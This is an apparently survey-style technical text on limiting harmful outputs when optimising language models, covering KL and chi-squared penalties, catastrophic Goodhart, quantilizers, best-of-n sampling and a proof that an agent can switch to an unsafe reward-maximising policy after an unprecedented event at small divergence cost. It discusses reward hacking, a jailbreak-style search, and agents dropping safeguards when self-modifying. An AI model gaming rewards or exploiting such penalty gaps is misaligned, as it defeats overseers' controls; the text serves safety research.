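A ratio cap of M implies that 1 + χ² is at most M, which in turn implies that the KL divergence is at most ln M. The budgets in this table are therefore on the same scale:

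| p(U) | KL of 10 nats | 1 + χ² = e¹⁰ | Ratio cap of e¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.52 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.39 | 0.00015 | 0.00000002 |

Making the reference model a thousand times safer lowers the cap's bound by a factor of 1,000 and the chi-squared bound by a factor of about 32, but barely changes the KL bound.

The stronger measures are also harder to check. A developer can estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log-ratio over sampled outputs. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁶ under q and 10⁻²⁰ under p contributes only 0.00003 nats to the KL divergence but 100 million to χ², and most test runs of 100,000 samples would not include it.

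Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, advise developers to think in total KL divergence instead of divergence per token. An average of only 0.02 nats per token adds up to the 10 nats in the table over 500 tokens.

### Why total variation is worse

Limiting the total variation distance seems more direct, because if q and p differ by at most c on every set of outputs, then q(U) can't exceed p(U) + c. But a limit of c = 0.01 still allows 1% of outputs to be unsafe, however small p(U) is.

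Cohen and colleagues consider the policy with the highest expected reward among those within a distance c of the reference policy. They prove that any action this policy makes more likely than the reference policy does is optimal for the reward. When the policy gives a single answer, moving 1% of the probability uses the same amount of the allowed distance wherever it goes, so the optimiser moves it all to the answer with the highest reward. If the reward is wrong and that answer is harmful, even a perfectly trustworthy reference model that would never give it offers no protection.

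A KL budget rules out any answer that is impossible under p, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider KL the better choice for safety. However, language models give almost every text some probability, so the protection in practice is a penalty that rises slowly as answers become rarer under p. If an answer has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, producing it in 1% of responses uses about 0.4 nats of the budget. All these limits are also relative to p, which may itself imitate a trusted source imperfectly.

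### Catastrophic Goodhart

The event bounds do not account for what the optimiser gains by using its budget. Kwa and colleagues ask how much true quality remains when training maximises a flawed reward. They write the reward as r = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the error. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

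Whether a small KL divergence from the reference model p limits a policy's average reward depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under p. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. A normal distribution is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under p, then for any target M and any budget ε above zero, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from p below ε.

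The construction takes three steps. Shift the reward so that its average under p is zero, and choose a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Scale down all other outputs to make room. The chosen outputs have rewards above t and occur with probability c/t, so they raise the average by at least about c. Their cost in divergence is at most about

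(c/t) × ln(1 / P(reward > t)),

where P is the probability under the reference model. For a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases. For c = 10:

| Threshold t | Frequency of extreme outputs | KL if P(reward > t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(reward > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
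| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

A further theorem extends this to language models, where adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text. Some policy therefore produces exactly the distribution of texts that the construction requires. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's level as the divergence shrinks, while the measured reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

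A model can become less safe even if the average doesn't change. In the last row of the table, one response in 100,000 is an extreme output, compared with one in 10¹⁸ under the heavy-tailed reference model. If those outputs are unsafe, the risk is about 3,000 times the target of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, even though the divergence is close to zero.

With light tails, a small KL divergence keeps the average reward close to that of the reference model. If the true utility V and the error X are also independent and V has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues conclude that average true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Suppose V and X are both normally distributed around zero, with variances 1 and 4. Reweighting the reference distribution by exp(r/β) then shifts the average of V to 1/β and that of X to 4/β, so one fifth of the gain in reward is true utility and the rest is error.

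Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. The true utility is again normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward is therefore correct on average at every level of utility, and the error is light-tailed. Yet selecting for higher and higher rewards brings the average utility back to zero, because nearly all the extreme scores belong to mediocre answers with large errors.

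### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, as did the Pythia model's rewards on random tokens. The shape of Starling's distribution on 30,000 random token sequences was ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for a real reference model.

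Sampling rarely reaches an extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-reward texts with an algorithm developed for jailbreaking. The best text scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise average reward by only 0.026 points. If the reward were heavy-tailed, an optimiser could gain a lot of reward with very little divergence.

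The results are reassuring for these two models but are weaker evidence about reward models in general, since the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the reward, whereas the theory concerns the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues think it would be unusual for the error to be heavy-tailed when the reward isn't. They suspect that overoptimisation in current systems comes mostly from dependence between error and utility.

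The theorem proves only that harmful policies exist, so a heavy tail also doesn't mean that training will find them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow. They expect worse results when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the average reward is large, the optimiser gains more from making its rare reward hacks more extreme, even though this sacrifices quality, than from making them less frequent.

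A bounded reward rules out heavy tails. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, the formula for q\* implies that the ratio is at most exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.05, this limit is 485 million, which is too large to be useful unless p(U) is far below one in a billion. Clipping rewards can also introduce new errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading program with clipped rewards gets the same reward for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

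### Adding a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues propose χPO, a version of DPO with a stronger penalty. The underlying objective is the average reward minus β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. Let w(y) = q(y)/p(y). The optimum satisfies

w(y) + ln w(y) = (r(y) − k)/β,

where k is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When w is large, the logarithm hardly matters, so the ratio grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially.

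This gives a much lower ratio cap. The average of w under p is 1, so at least one output has w ≤ 1, and for that output w + ln w is at most 1. For any other output, the right-hand side can be larger by at most R/β. Where w is above 1 its logarithm is positive, and therefore

w(y) ≤ 1 + R/β.

With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the cap is 21 instead of 485 million. In the four-answer example, with the same wrong guess, the worthless rare answer now gets 0.5% instead of 96%, and the well-documented answer gets 99%.

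In the training code, χPO replaces ln w in the DPO loss with w + ln w and limits how large the difference between the two answers in a pair can count. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its average reward falls short of that of any comparison policy by at most a constant times

V × e^(2R) × √(C × ln(N/δ) / n).

Here C is 1 + χ² for the comparison policy, N is the number of models training could choose from, n is the number of comparisons, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. V bounds the difference in β(w + ln w) between two answers to the same prompt. The bound depends on coverage only for the comparison policy. DPO has no such guarantee, and its errors can depend on the worst-covered policy it might choose.

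The theorem requires several things:

- The reference model generated both answers in every pair, and the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.
- The network can represent the optimal policy, and training finds the best solution to its loss.
- The limit V holds for all answers under every candidate model.
- Someone sets β to suit the comparison policy's C, which is unknown in practice. Without this knowledge, the bound grows with C instead of √C.

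The guarantee depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which excludes, for example, cyclical preferences, where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences no algorithm can offer a comparable guarantee, even with unlimited data and a well-covered best policy.

The theorem concerns average reward and doesn't bound q(U). If safe answers have a reward of 1, unsafe ones have a reward of 0, and the comparison policy is always safe, then a shortfall of ε in average reward allows an unsafe answer with probability ε. Since the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, reducing it to 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ would take about 10¹⁷ comparisons, even if every other factor were 1.

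The ratio cap would be a better basis for a safety guarantee, but it is certain to hold only at the exact optimum. The limit in the training loss applies only to recorded pairs, so a real network could still give some unrecorded answer a far larger ratio.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The figures show how often the judge preferred the trained model's summary to a baseline:

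| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, the two perform almost equally well. The chi-squared term helps mainly when the penalty is weak or training runs too long. The experiment measured quality and did not test whether χPO also makes harmful answers rarer. *SquareχPO* (2025) builds on the same loss to add robustness and formal privacy protection for the preference data.

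### Lowering the probability of known bad outputs

Some training methods directly lower the probability of particular bad texts. This is also called a likelihood penalty, but it doesn't need a reference model. Given a bad output y, each training step changes the network's weights to reduce ln q(y). The penalty affects only outputs that someone has found and others the network treats as similar.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same limitation, since it directly lowers the probability of a bad output only after sampling it. As the model improves, bad outputs become rarer in the samples and their probability falls more slowly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe, which trains a second model to find them. The second model's target is the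 distribution proportional to

q(y) × exp(−b × r(y)),

where b is a positive number. This favours outputs that have a low reward but that the main model is still fairly likely to produce.

At each step, the program draws one set of answers from the main model for ordinary reinforcement learning and another from the second model. It weights the second set to correct for differences from the target, then lowers the main model's probability of those answers. The target changes as the main model learns, so the program keeps using the second model to look for whatever failures remain. The second model's training loss favors covering many kinds of bad output over finding one kind reliably.

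Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on DistilGPT2, using the prompt "This man is a" and two-token answers. With answers this short, they could calculate the exact total probability of a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

They then trained models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, and counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below a strict threshold. RePULSe achieved a better balance between average reward and the rate of bad answers, even with half as many updates to the main model to compensate for its extra sampling. It also seemed to resist an automated jailbreak better, but that test used only ten prompts.

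The method offers no proof, and the tests can't reveal very small risks. For the smaller model, Zhao and colleagues drew 50,000 test answers after each training run, so by the rule of three, even finding no bad answers would only show a rate below about 6 in 100,000. Their definition of a bad answer also depends on the reward model, so a harmful answer with a mistakenly high score would not be penalized. Zhao and colleagues also note that the second model learns to be harmful and would be dangerous if a capable version leaked.

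### Where the freed probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one output's probability has to raise others. DPO has the same problem, because its loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with "I can't help" (50%), "I won't help" (40%) or a harmful answer (10%), and the data prefer the first refusal to the second. These two results of training have exactly the same DPO loss:

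| | Before | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help" | 50% | 85% | 5% |
| "I won't help" | 40% | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| Harmful answer | 10% | 8.2% | 94.6% |

In both cases, the ratio between the probabilities of the two refusals has grown tenfold, and the loss depends only on that change. The KL penalty in the theory behind DPO would also depend on the probability of the harmful answer, but the loss on this pair does not.

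Razin, Malladi and colleagues found in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that results like B do occur. They trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. In OLMo-1B, the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

Their explanation uses the matrix that turns a model's internal state into token scores. Training on the pair "No" and "Never" pushes the internal state along the difference between the two tokens' rows in this matrix. What the tokens share, such as their negative meaning, largely cancels out, and the remaining direction may point towards "Yes".

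The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt, marked refusals as preferred and trained with DPO. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

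In these experiments, adding an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answers prevented the drop in refusal rates. Removing pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations raised refusal rates further, but only when 5% to 15% of the data was kept. The rates fell again when more was kept. Razin and colleagues could easily classify the answers that gained probability because each one either refused or complied. They say it is difficult to describe which kinds of answers gain probability for ordinary prompts.

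## Choosing among samples drawn from a trusted model

Training against a penalty can move probability to answers nobody has examined, whereas selection leaves the reference model p unchanged. A program draws answers from p and uses a score to choose which one the user receives. Even if the score is badly wrong, the user can only receive an answer that p produced, which limits how much more frequent a harmful answer can become than it is under p.

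### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a formal version of this idea, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution p, an estimate u(y) of each output's utility, and a fraction f. It ranks the outputs by u, keeps the best ones until their total probability under p reaches f, and draws one of them in proportion to p. Every kept output therefore has

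q(y) = p(y) / f,

and every other output has q(y) = 0. (An output on the boundary keeps only the part of its probability that fits.) At f = 1 the quantilizer simply imitates p, and as f approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser, which always picks the output with the highest estimate. For p, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, suggests a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them.

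Suppose a charity uses a trusted model to write fundraising letters and a second model to predict how much money each letter will raise, and the letter with the highest prediction describes an emergency that never happened.

| Letter | Trusted model | Predicted donation | Quantilizer (f = 0.1) | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented emergency | 0.1% | $90 | 1% | 100% |
| Story of one family | 5.9% | $40 | 59% | 0% |
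| Last year's results | 24% | $30 | 40% | 0% |
| Plain request | 70% | $10 | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer raises the average prediction from $16.65 to $36.50, but sends the dishonest letter ten times as often as the trusted model does.

Ten is the most that any output can gain at f = 0.1. Let c(y) be the harm that output y does, where c is any function that is never negative. No output has more than 1/f times its trusted probability, so

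Σ q(y) × c(y) ≤ (1/f) × Σ p(y) × c(y).

Expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/f. The estimate u doesn't appear in the inequality, so the bound holds however inaccurate u is. Setting c to 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for all others gives q(U) ≤ p(U)/f, which is the ratio-cap inequality with M = 1/f.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) applies the same reasoning to the utility estimate u. If u is too high by at most c on average under p, it is too high by at most c/f on average under the quantilizer. A developer who can accept an average overestimate of r would set f to c/r. The paper compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. If the heap has 1,000 apples and the rotten one looks best, a maximiser always takes it, while a quantilizer with f = 0.01 takes it one time in ten.

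### Why no other rule does better

If a rule must keep expected harm within 1/f times the trusted model's level for every possible harm function, it can't give any output y a probability above p(y)/f, where p(y) is the trusted model's probability for y. Otherwise, a harm function that is positive only for y would break the limit. A quantilizer gets the highest average estimate under these caps by filling outputs to their caps, starting with the highest estimate, until the probabilities add up to 1.

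Ryan Carey's *when to use quantilization* (2019) extends the argument to true utility, defined as the estimate u minus a hidden cost. If the hidden cost averages at most k under p, a quantilizer's average true utility is at least its average estimate minus k/f. For a suitable f, no other rule can guarantee more. With k = $1 in the letter example, the guaranteed value per letter is $15.65 at f = 1, $28.83 at f = 0.3 and $26.50 at f = 0.1. At f = 0.001, where only the invented emergency remains, it falls to −$910.

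Carey also explains why adding a likelihood bonus to the score and taking the maximum isn't enough. This rule tends to settle on a single output y, so the ratio of its distribution to the trusted distribution p is 1/p(y) at that output, which can be very large.

The optimality result assumes that the hidden part of an action's value can only be negative. Carey finds that if hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. The trusted distribution may have a good average only because large harms and benefits cancel out, and a quantilizer may multiply the harms by 1/f while discarding the benefits. MIRI lists this as a known weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey considers it an open question whether any important real task satisfies the assumptions.

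### Serving one of n samples

A program can't rank every possible text. Adam Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the natural approximation, which is to draw 1/f answers from a language model and return the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, which many developers already use to improve answers.

Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, gives a short proof that the ratio cap survives the approximation. A user can receive the answer y only if at least one of the n draws is y. Each draw is y with probability p(y), and the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Therefore

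q(y) ≤ n × p(y), and q(U) ≤ n × p(U).

The proof holds however the program chooses among the draws, whether the scorer is excellent, random or malicious. The cap also doesn't depend on the length of the answer, whereas the cap for top-p grows with every token.

For n = 64 and p(U) = one in a million, q(U) is at most 64 in a million, and a scorer that always ranks unsafe answers highest almost reaches this limit. The service with 315 million responses a year would go from an average of 315 failures a year to an average of at most about 20,000. To meet its target of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ per response, the reference model's p(U) would have to be at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A KL budget of ln 64 (4.16 nats) would allow q(U) to reach about 35%.

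The actual risk depends on the scorer. If 1% of the reference model's answers are unsafe and n is 64, a scorer that always prefers unsafe answers returns one 47% of the time. A scorer that ignores safety leaves the risk at 1%, and one that always ranks unsafe answers last reduces it to practically zero. The bound of 64% holds for all three scorers and requires no trust in the scorer.

This method requires trust in p, which Vijayavallabh proposes to check by sampling. If N draws are all clean, then by the rule of three, p(U) is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence, so q(U) is at most about 3n/N. With n = 64, it takes 19,200 clean draws to show at that confidence level that a response has less than a 1% chance of closely reproducing one protected passage. The result holds only for the prompt and decoding settings tested.

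Best-of-n is slightly worse than a true quantilizer with the same cap. If all answers are ranked from best to worst, the answer from best-of-64 is on average 1.5% of the way down, and the answer from a quantilizer with f = 1/64 is on average 0.8% of the way down. A program can come close to the quantilizer by drawing 6,400 answers, a hundred times as many as best-of-64, keeping the 100 highest-scoring ones and picking one of those at random. Each draw has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the user, so the cap is again 6,400/100 = 64.

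### When more samples make answers worse

The factor-n bound is useful for harms that are very rare under p. Ordinary mistakes are much more common, and best-of-n can make them frequent without violating the bound. Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly 40% of the time, and a reward model scores these answers 0.8. Most of the wrong answers score 0.3, but one answer in 1,000 contains a persuasive error and scores 1.0. The chance that best-of-n returns the persuasive error is 6.2% at n = 64, 63% at n = 1,000 and 99.97% at n = 8,192. The bound reaches 1 at n = 1,000, so from there on it places no limit on this probability.

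Huang, Block and colleagues analyse this decline in general in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on answers drawn from p. A ratio cap of n limits the average error on the served answers to √n × ε, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz step that gave the chi-squared bound on q(U). If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.4 at n = 64. At n = 400 it reaches 1, the largest possible error, and so rules nothing out.

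Their main theorem compares best-of-n with any other policy. Let R be the highest possible reward and C, as in the χPO bound, 1 plus the policy's chi-squared divergence from p, which is small when p covers the policy's answers well. If n is at least a constant times C × ln(R/ε), the average true reward of best-of-n falls short of the policy's by at most a constant times

R × C × ln(R/ε) / n + √n × ε.

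The first term shrinks with n because more draws make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second grows because more draws also turn up more answers that the reward model overrates. Even at the best n, the bound is proportional to the cube root of C × ε² (for R = 1, leaving out logarithms). Huang and colleagues prove that the best guarantee any method can offer is proportional to the square root of C × ε². For C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the cube root is 0.12 and the square root is 0.04. They also prove that the cube-root rate is a weakness of best-of-n itself, since for every n there are problems on which it does that badly.

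Best-of-n does much better if the ratio of the competing policy's probabilities to those of p is capped. An n somewhat above that cap then gives nearly the best possible rate. In practice, nobody knows the right n for a given prompt, and exceeding it makes answers worse.

### Rejection sampling with a pessimistic target

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate setting β for caution, so that n only determines how much computation to spend. It aims for the distribution

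q(y) = p(y) × w(y), with w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where r is the reward model's score and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution maximises the average score minus β times half the chi-squared divergence. It therefore brings the kind of penalty used in χPO to the moment of generation, with no further training. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw n answers from p, score them, and find the λ for which the average of w over these answers is 1.
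2. Draw new answers one at a time, and accept each with probability w(y)/M, where M = (R − λ)/β is the largest possible weight.
3. Return the first accepted answer. If n draws pass without one, return one further draw from p.

In the maths example with β = 0.1, λ is about 0.55. The weights are 4.5 for the persuasive error, 2.5 for a correct answer and 0 for the other wrong answers. The algorithm accepts the persuasive error whenever it draws it, and accepts 55% of the correct answers it draws. Correct answers are 400 times as common as the persuasive error, so the algorithm returns a correct answer 99.6% of the time and the persuasive error 0.4% of the time. A larger n makes the estimate of λ more accurate but doesn't increase the weight of the error.

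This also helps with safety, because with an exact λ no weight exceeds 1 + R/β, which is 11 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. If p(U) is one in a million, q(U) is at most 11 in a million for any n, while the bound for best-of-8,192 is 0.8%.

The theorem for InferenceTimePessimism requires n to be at least a constant times (R/β) × ln(R/(βε)). The shortfall is then at most a constant times

√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β.

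Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms of the bound equal and matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant. Developers usually don't know C and ε, so they have to tune β by trial and error. For a fixed β, the bound doesn't get worse as n grows, though actual performance can still decline if it starts out better than the bound. Rejection sampling from the KL-penalised policy would need far more draws, because its weights can grow exponentially in R/β.

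Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH) and multiple-choice questions in maths and chemistry, using small open models. They generated 20,000 answers per question and resampled from these. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism kept rising. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single draw for Phi-3-Mini on MATH. The margins of error are about 4 points.

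| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Many of the differences across the experiments are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect that the tasks favour best-of-n. When every answer is either right or wrong, the ideal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so its ratio cap equals C, and best-of-n should in theory do nearly as well as possible. They expect a larger gap between the methods on tasks such as grading whole proofs. None of the experiments measured harmful answers.

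### Rare abilities need many samples

Best-of-n can only select outputs that the trusted model sometimes produces. If the model solves a task with probability s, it takes about 3/s draws to have a 95% chance of getting at least one solution. When s is 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 draws, and if the probability of a harmful output, p(U), is one in a million, the chance of harm is at most 3%. When s is also one in a million, it takes 3 million draws, and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore useful only for tasks that the trusted model solves far more often than it produces harmful outputs.

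Jermyn's main objection is that selecting harder makes both useful and dangerous outputs more likely. A model that imitates good people is very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, and also very unlikely to try to take over the world. With many draws, a model asked to write as a biologist might write as a better biologist than any alive, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be one. He adds that selection is an inefficient way to gain ability. It takes 64 draws to get 6 bits of optimisation (halving the candidates 6 times) and about a million draws to get 20. Training a larger model for longer may well be a more efficient way to get the same improvement.

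One reply to his post accepts the trade-off but says that quantilizers should instead be compared with systems that don't imitate anyone. Quantilizers are meant to be safer than those systems when the imitated behaviour is safe and the task needs little filtering. This seems right, and it restricts the method to fairly easy tasks. The same reply suggests reducing the computation needed by training a student model on the filtered answers.

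Another reply proposes feeding a model's own outputs back into its training, so that its standard for a good result gradually improves. Jermyn still worries that a continuous path might lead from an average human to a dangerous model. The cap multiplies with each round, which supports his concern. If each round keeps the best tenth and the model learns the result exactly, then after ten rounds an output can be up to 10 billion times as likely as it was from the original humans.

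Taylor's paper also has a version called targeted impact. MIRI describes it as requiring low impact only within a chosen domain, so that the benefits can grow faster than the harms. Jermyn couldn't see how the resulting algorithm differs from ordinary quantilization and asked readers to explain, but none of the replies did.

### Harm spread over many choices

A quantilizer's bound applies only to a single choice. Suppose an assistant adjusts a patient's dose by a small step each day, and the trusted model is equally likely to raise or lower it. No single step is harmful, but twenty increases in a row amount to an overdose. Under the trusted model, this happens about once in a million 20-day periods. A quantilizer with f = 0.5 that scores increases above decreases raises the dose every day, so the overdose is certain. Each choice is no more than twice as likely as under the trusted model,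 but over twenty days these factors of two multiply to about a million.

If harms simply add up from day to day, repetition is less of a problem, because the expected total is then at most 1/f times the trusted model's. Repetition is more dangerous when harm comes from a combination of choices, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The remedy is to choose once among complete plans, so that the factor 1/f applies only once. For a written answer, this means scoring whole drafts. If a program instead picks the best of 64 continuations for every block of 10 tokens, the cap for a 200-token answer is 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶. In a conversation, the program can't draw the whole exchange in advance, because the user's replies depend on its answers.

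An agent that settles for good results might still build a maximiser to obtain them. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such actions are rare in the trusted distribution. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds other agents. An agent that rewrites its own code many times also has many chances to drop the method.

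### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Every bound in this section multiplies a quantity measured under p. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted p would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. They also worry about using f as a control, because lowering it seems to improve results while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure.

According to a reply to Jermyn, the guarantee fails if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubts that useful limits exist. Strictly, the theorem needs only a finite average cost under p. But an action with a probability of 10⁻¹² and a cost of 10¹⁵ adds 1,000 to that average, and no sample of realistic size would contain it. Bounds on the probability of U avoid this problem because they count every unsafe output equally, but they therefore don't distinguish a minor harm from a catastrophe.

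For copyright, Vijayavallabh could at least look for a model trained only on openly licensed text, which should not include the protected works. The largest one that passed his checks, Comma-7B, is far less capable than the leading models, and he says he doesn't know where a vetted model as capable as those would come from. For safety in general, Jermyn suggests training a model on human text and asking it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. He notes that the model might instead write as someone who only believes they are good. According to the reply that defended quantilizers, an unsafe training distribution is a more serious problem than the statistical drawbacks of filtering.

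## When the reference model is itself a learned imitation

Quantilizers and KL penalties both need a trusted distribution p, but no program can look up how likely a trusted person is to write a given answer. Developers therefore train a model to imitate examples collected from people they trust. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reference model for a KL penalty is often such a model, fine-tuned on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The penalty is still standard, and *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) advises against simply removing it, because training without any constraint often produces incoherent text.

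Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that people trust the demonstrators, but the penalty measures the distance to an imitation of them. They argue that a capable optimiser can stay close to the imitation while doing things the demonstrators would never do.

### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Let h be the distribution of answers the demonstrators would give. Training the imitator makes KL(h ‖ p) small, and the penalty keeps KL(q ‖ p) small. Safety requires KL(q ‖ h) to be small, which doesn't follow from the other two.

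Cohen and colleagues prove this with a biased coin. Suppose heads represents a harmful option that the demonstrators (h) never choose, but the imitator (p) gives it a probability of 1%. Then KL(h ‖ p) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. If the served distribution q copies the imitator exactly, KL(q ‖ p) is zero. But q produces heads 1% of the time and h never does, so KL(q ‖ h) is infinite. Optimising for heads could raise their share to 10% while increasing KL(q ‖ p) to only 0.14 nats.

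The imitator's training barely penalizes this mistake. KL(h ‖ p) averages over what the demonstrators do, so giving probability to an option they never choose increases the KL only by reducing the probability of the options they do choose.

More data helps only slowly, even in this simple case. A Bayesian learner that initially considers every rate of heads equally likely gives heads a probability of 1/(n + 2) after seeing n tails and no heads. After a billion tails, an optimiser can still make heads certain while incurring a penalty of 20.7 nats. Each tenfold increase in the data adds only 2.3 nats to this penalty.

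### Why an unprecedented event makes misbehaviour cheap

The main theorem concerns situations for which the imitator has no data. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which combines many candidate models of the demonstrators. Each candidate starts with a prior weight, which then grows or shrinks according to how well the candidate predicted the recorded actions. The imitator's prediction, called a Bayesian mixture, is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions.

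The candidates in Solomonoff induction are all the models a program could compute. The method is idealised, and no computer can carry it out exactly. A program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simple models start with more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or recognises it.

Now let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first message dated 2031. The proof has four steps:

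1. For every candidate model, construct a twin that behaves identically until E happens. From then on, the twin follows a policy π that earns a nearly maximal reward.
2. The twin's program needs Δ extra bits, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Since E has never happened, the twin and the original have made the same predictions so far. No amount of data has changed the ratio of their weights.
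4. When E happens, the twins together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict π.

For every later sequence of actions y, the imitator's probability therefore satisfies

p(y) ≥ 2^(−Δ) × π(y).

The base-2 logarithm of π(y)/p(y) is then at most Δ, and averaging it under π gives

KL(π ‖ p) ≤ Δ bits, with Δ = K(r) + K(E) + K(v × p(x)) + d.

Here r is the reward function, x is the history so far, and v is the value that π has to exceed, which can be any number below the maximum. The search for π uses the product v × p(x) to decide when to stop. The constant d covers fixed instructions, such as a tree search and Bayes' rule, and doesn't depend on E or on how long the agent runs.

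Cohen and colleagues write the bound as Δ/log 2. With base-2 logarithms, log 2 is 1, so this agrees with the result above. With natural logarithms, the proof gives Δ × ln 2 nats, so the published formula, which divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, is true but about twice as large as necessary. For Δ = 100 bits, the correct conversion is 69 nats, while the published formula gives 144.

The agent adds divergence from p only once, when it switches to π. After the switch, the twins predict everything π does, so an agent can follow π for a million tokens at an average of 0.00007 nats per token. It can also copy p until E happens, which adds no divergence and leaves the whole limit available for the switch. A limit below 69 nats still allows a partial switch. Following π with probability λ and p otherwise adds at most λ × 69 nats, so a limit of 10 nats allows a 14% chance of following π.

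A ratio cap gives more protection against this construction. With M = e¹⁰ and Δ = 100 bits, the agent can follow π with probability at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. If Δ were 20 bits, the limit would be about 2%. These numbers assume that p gives π no more probability than the theorem guarantees, but a real imitator might give it far more.

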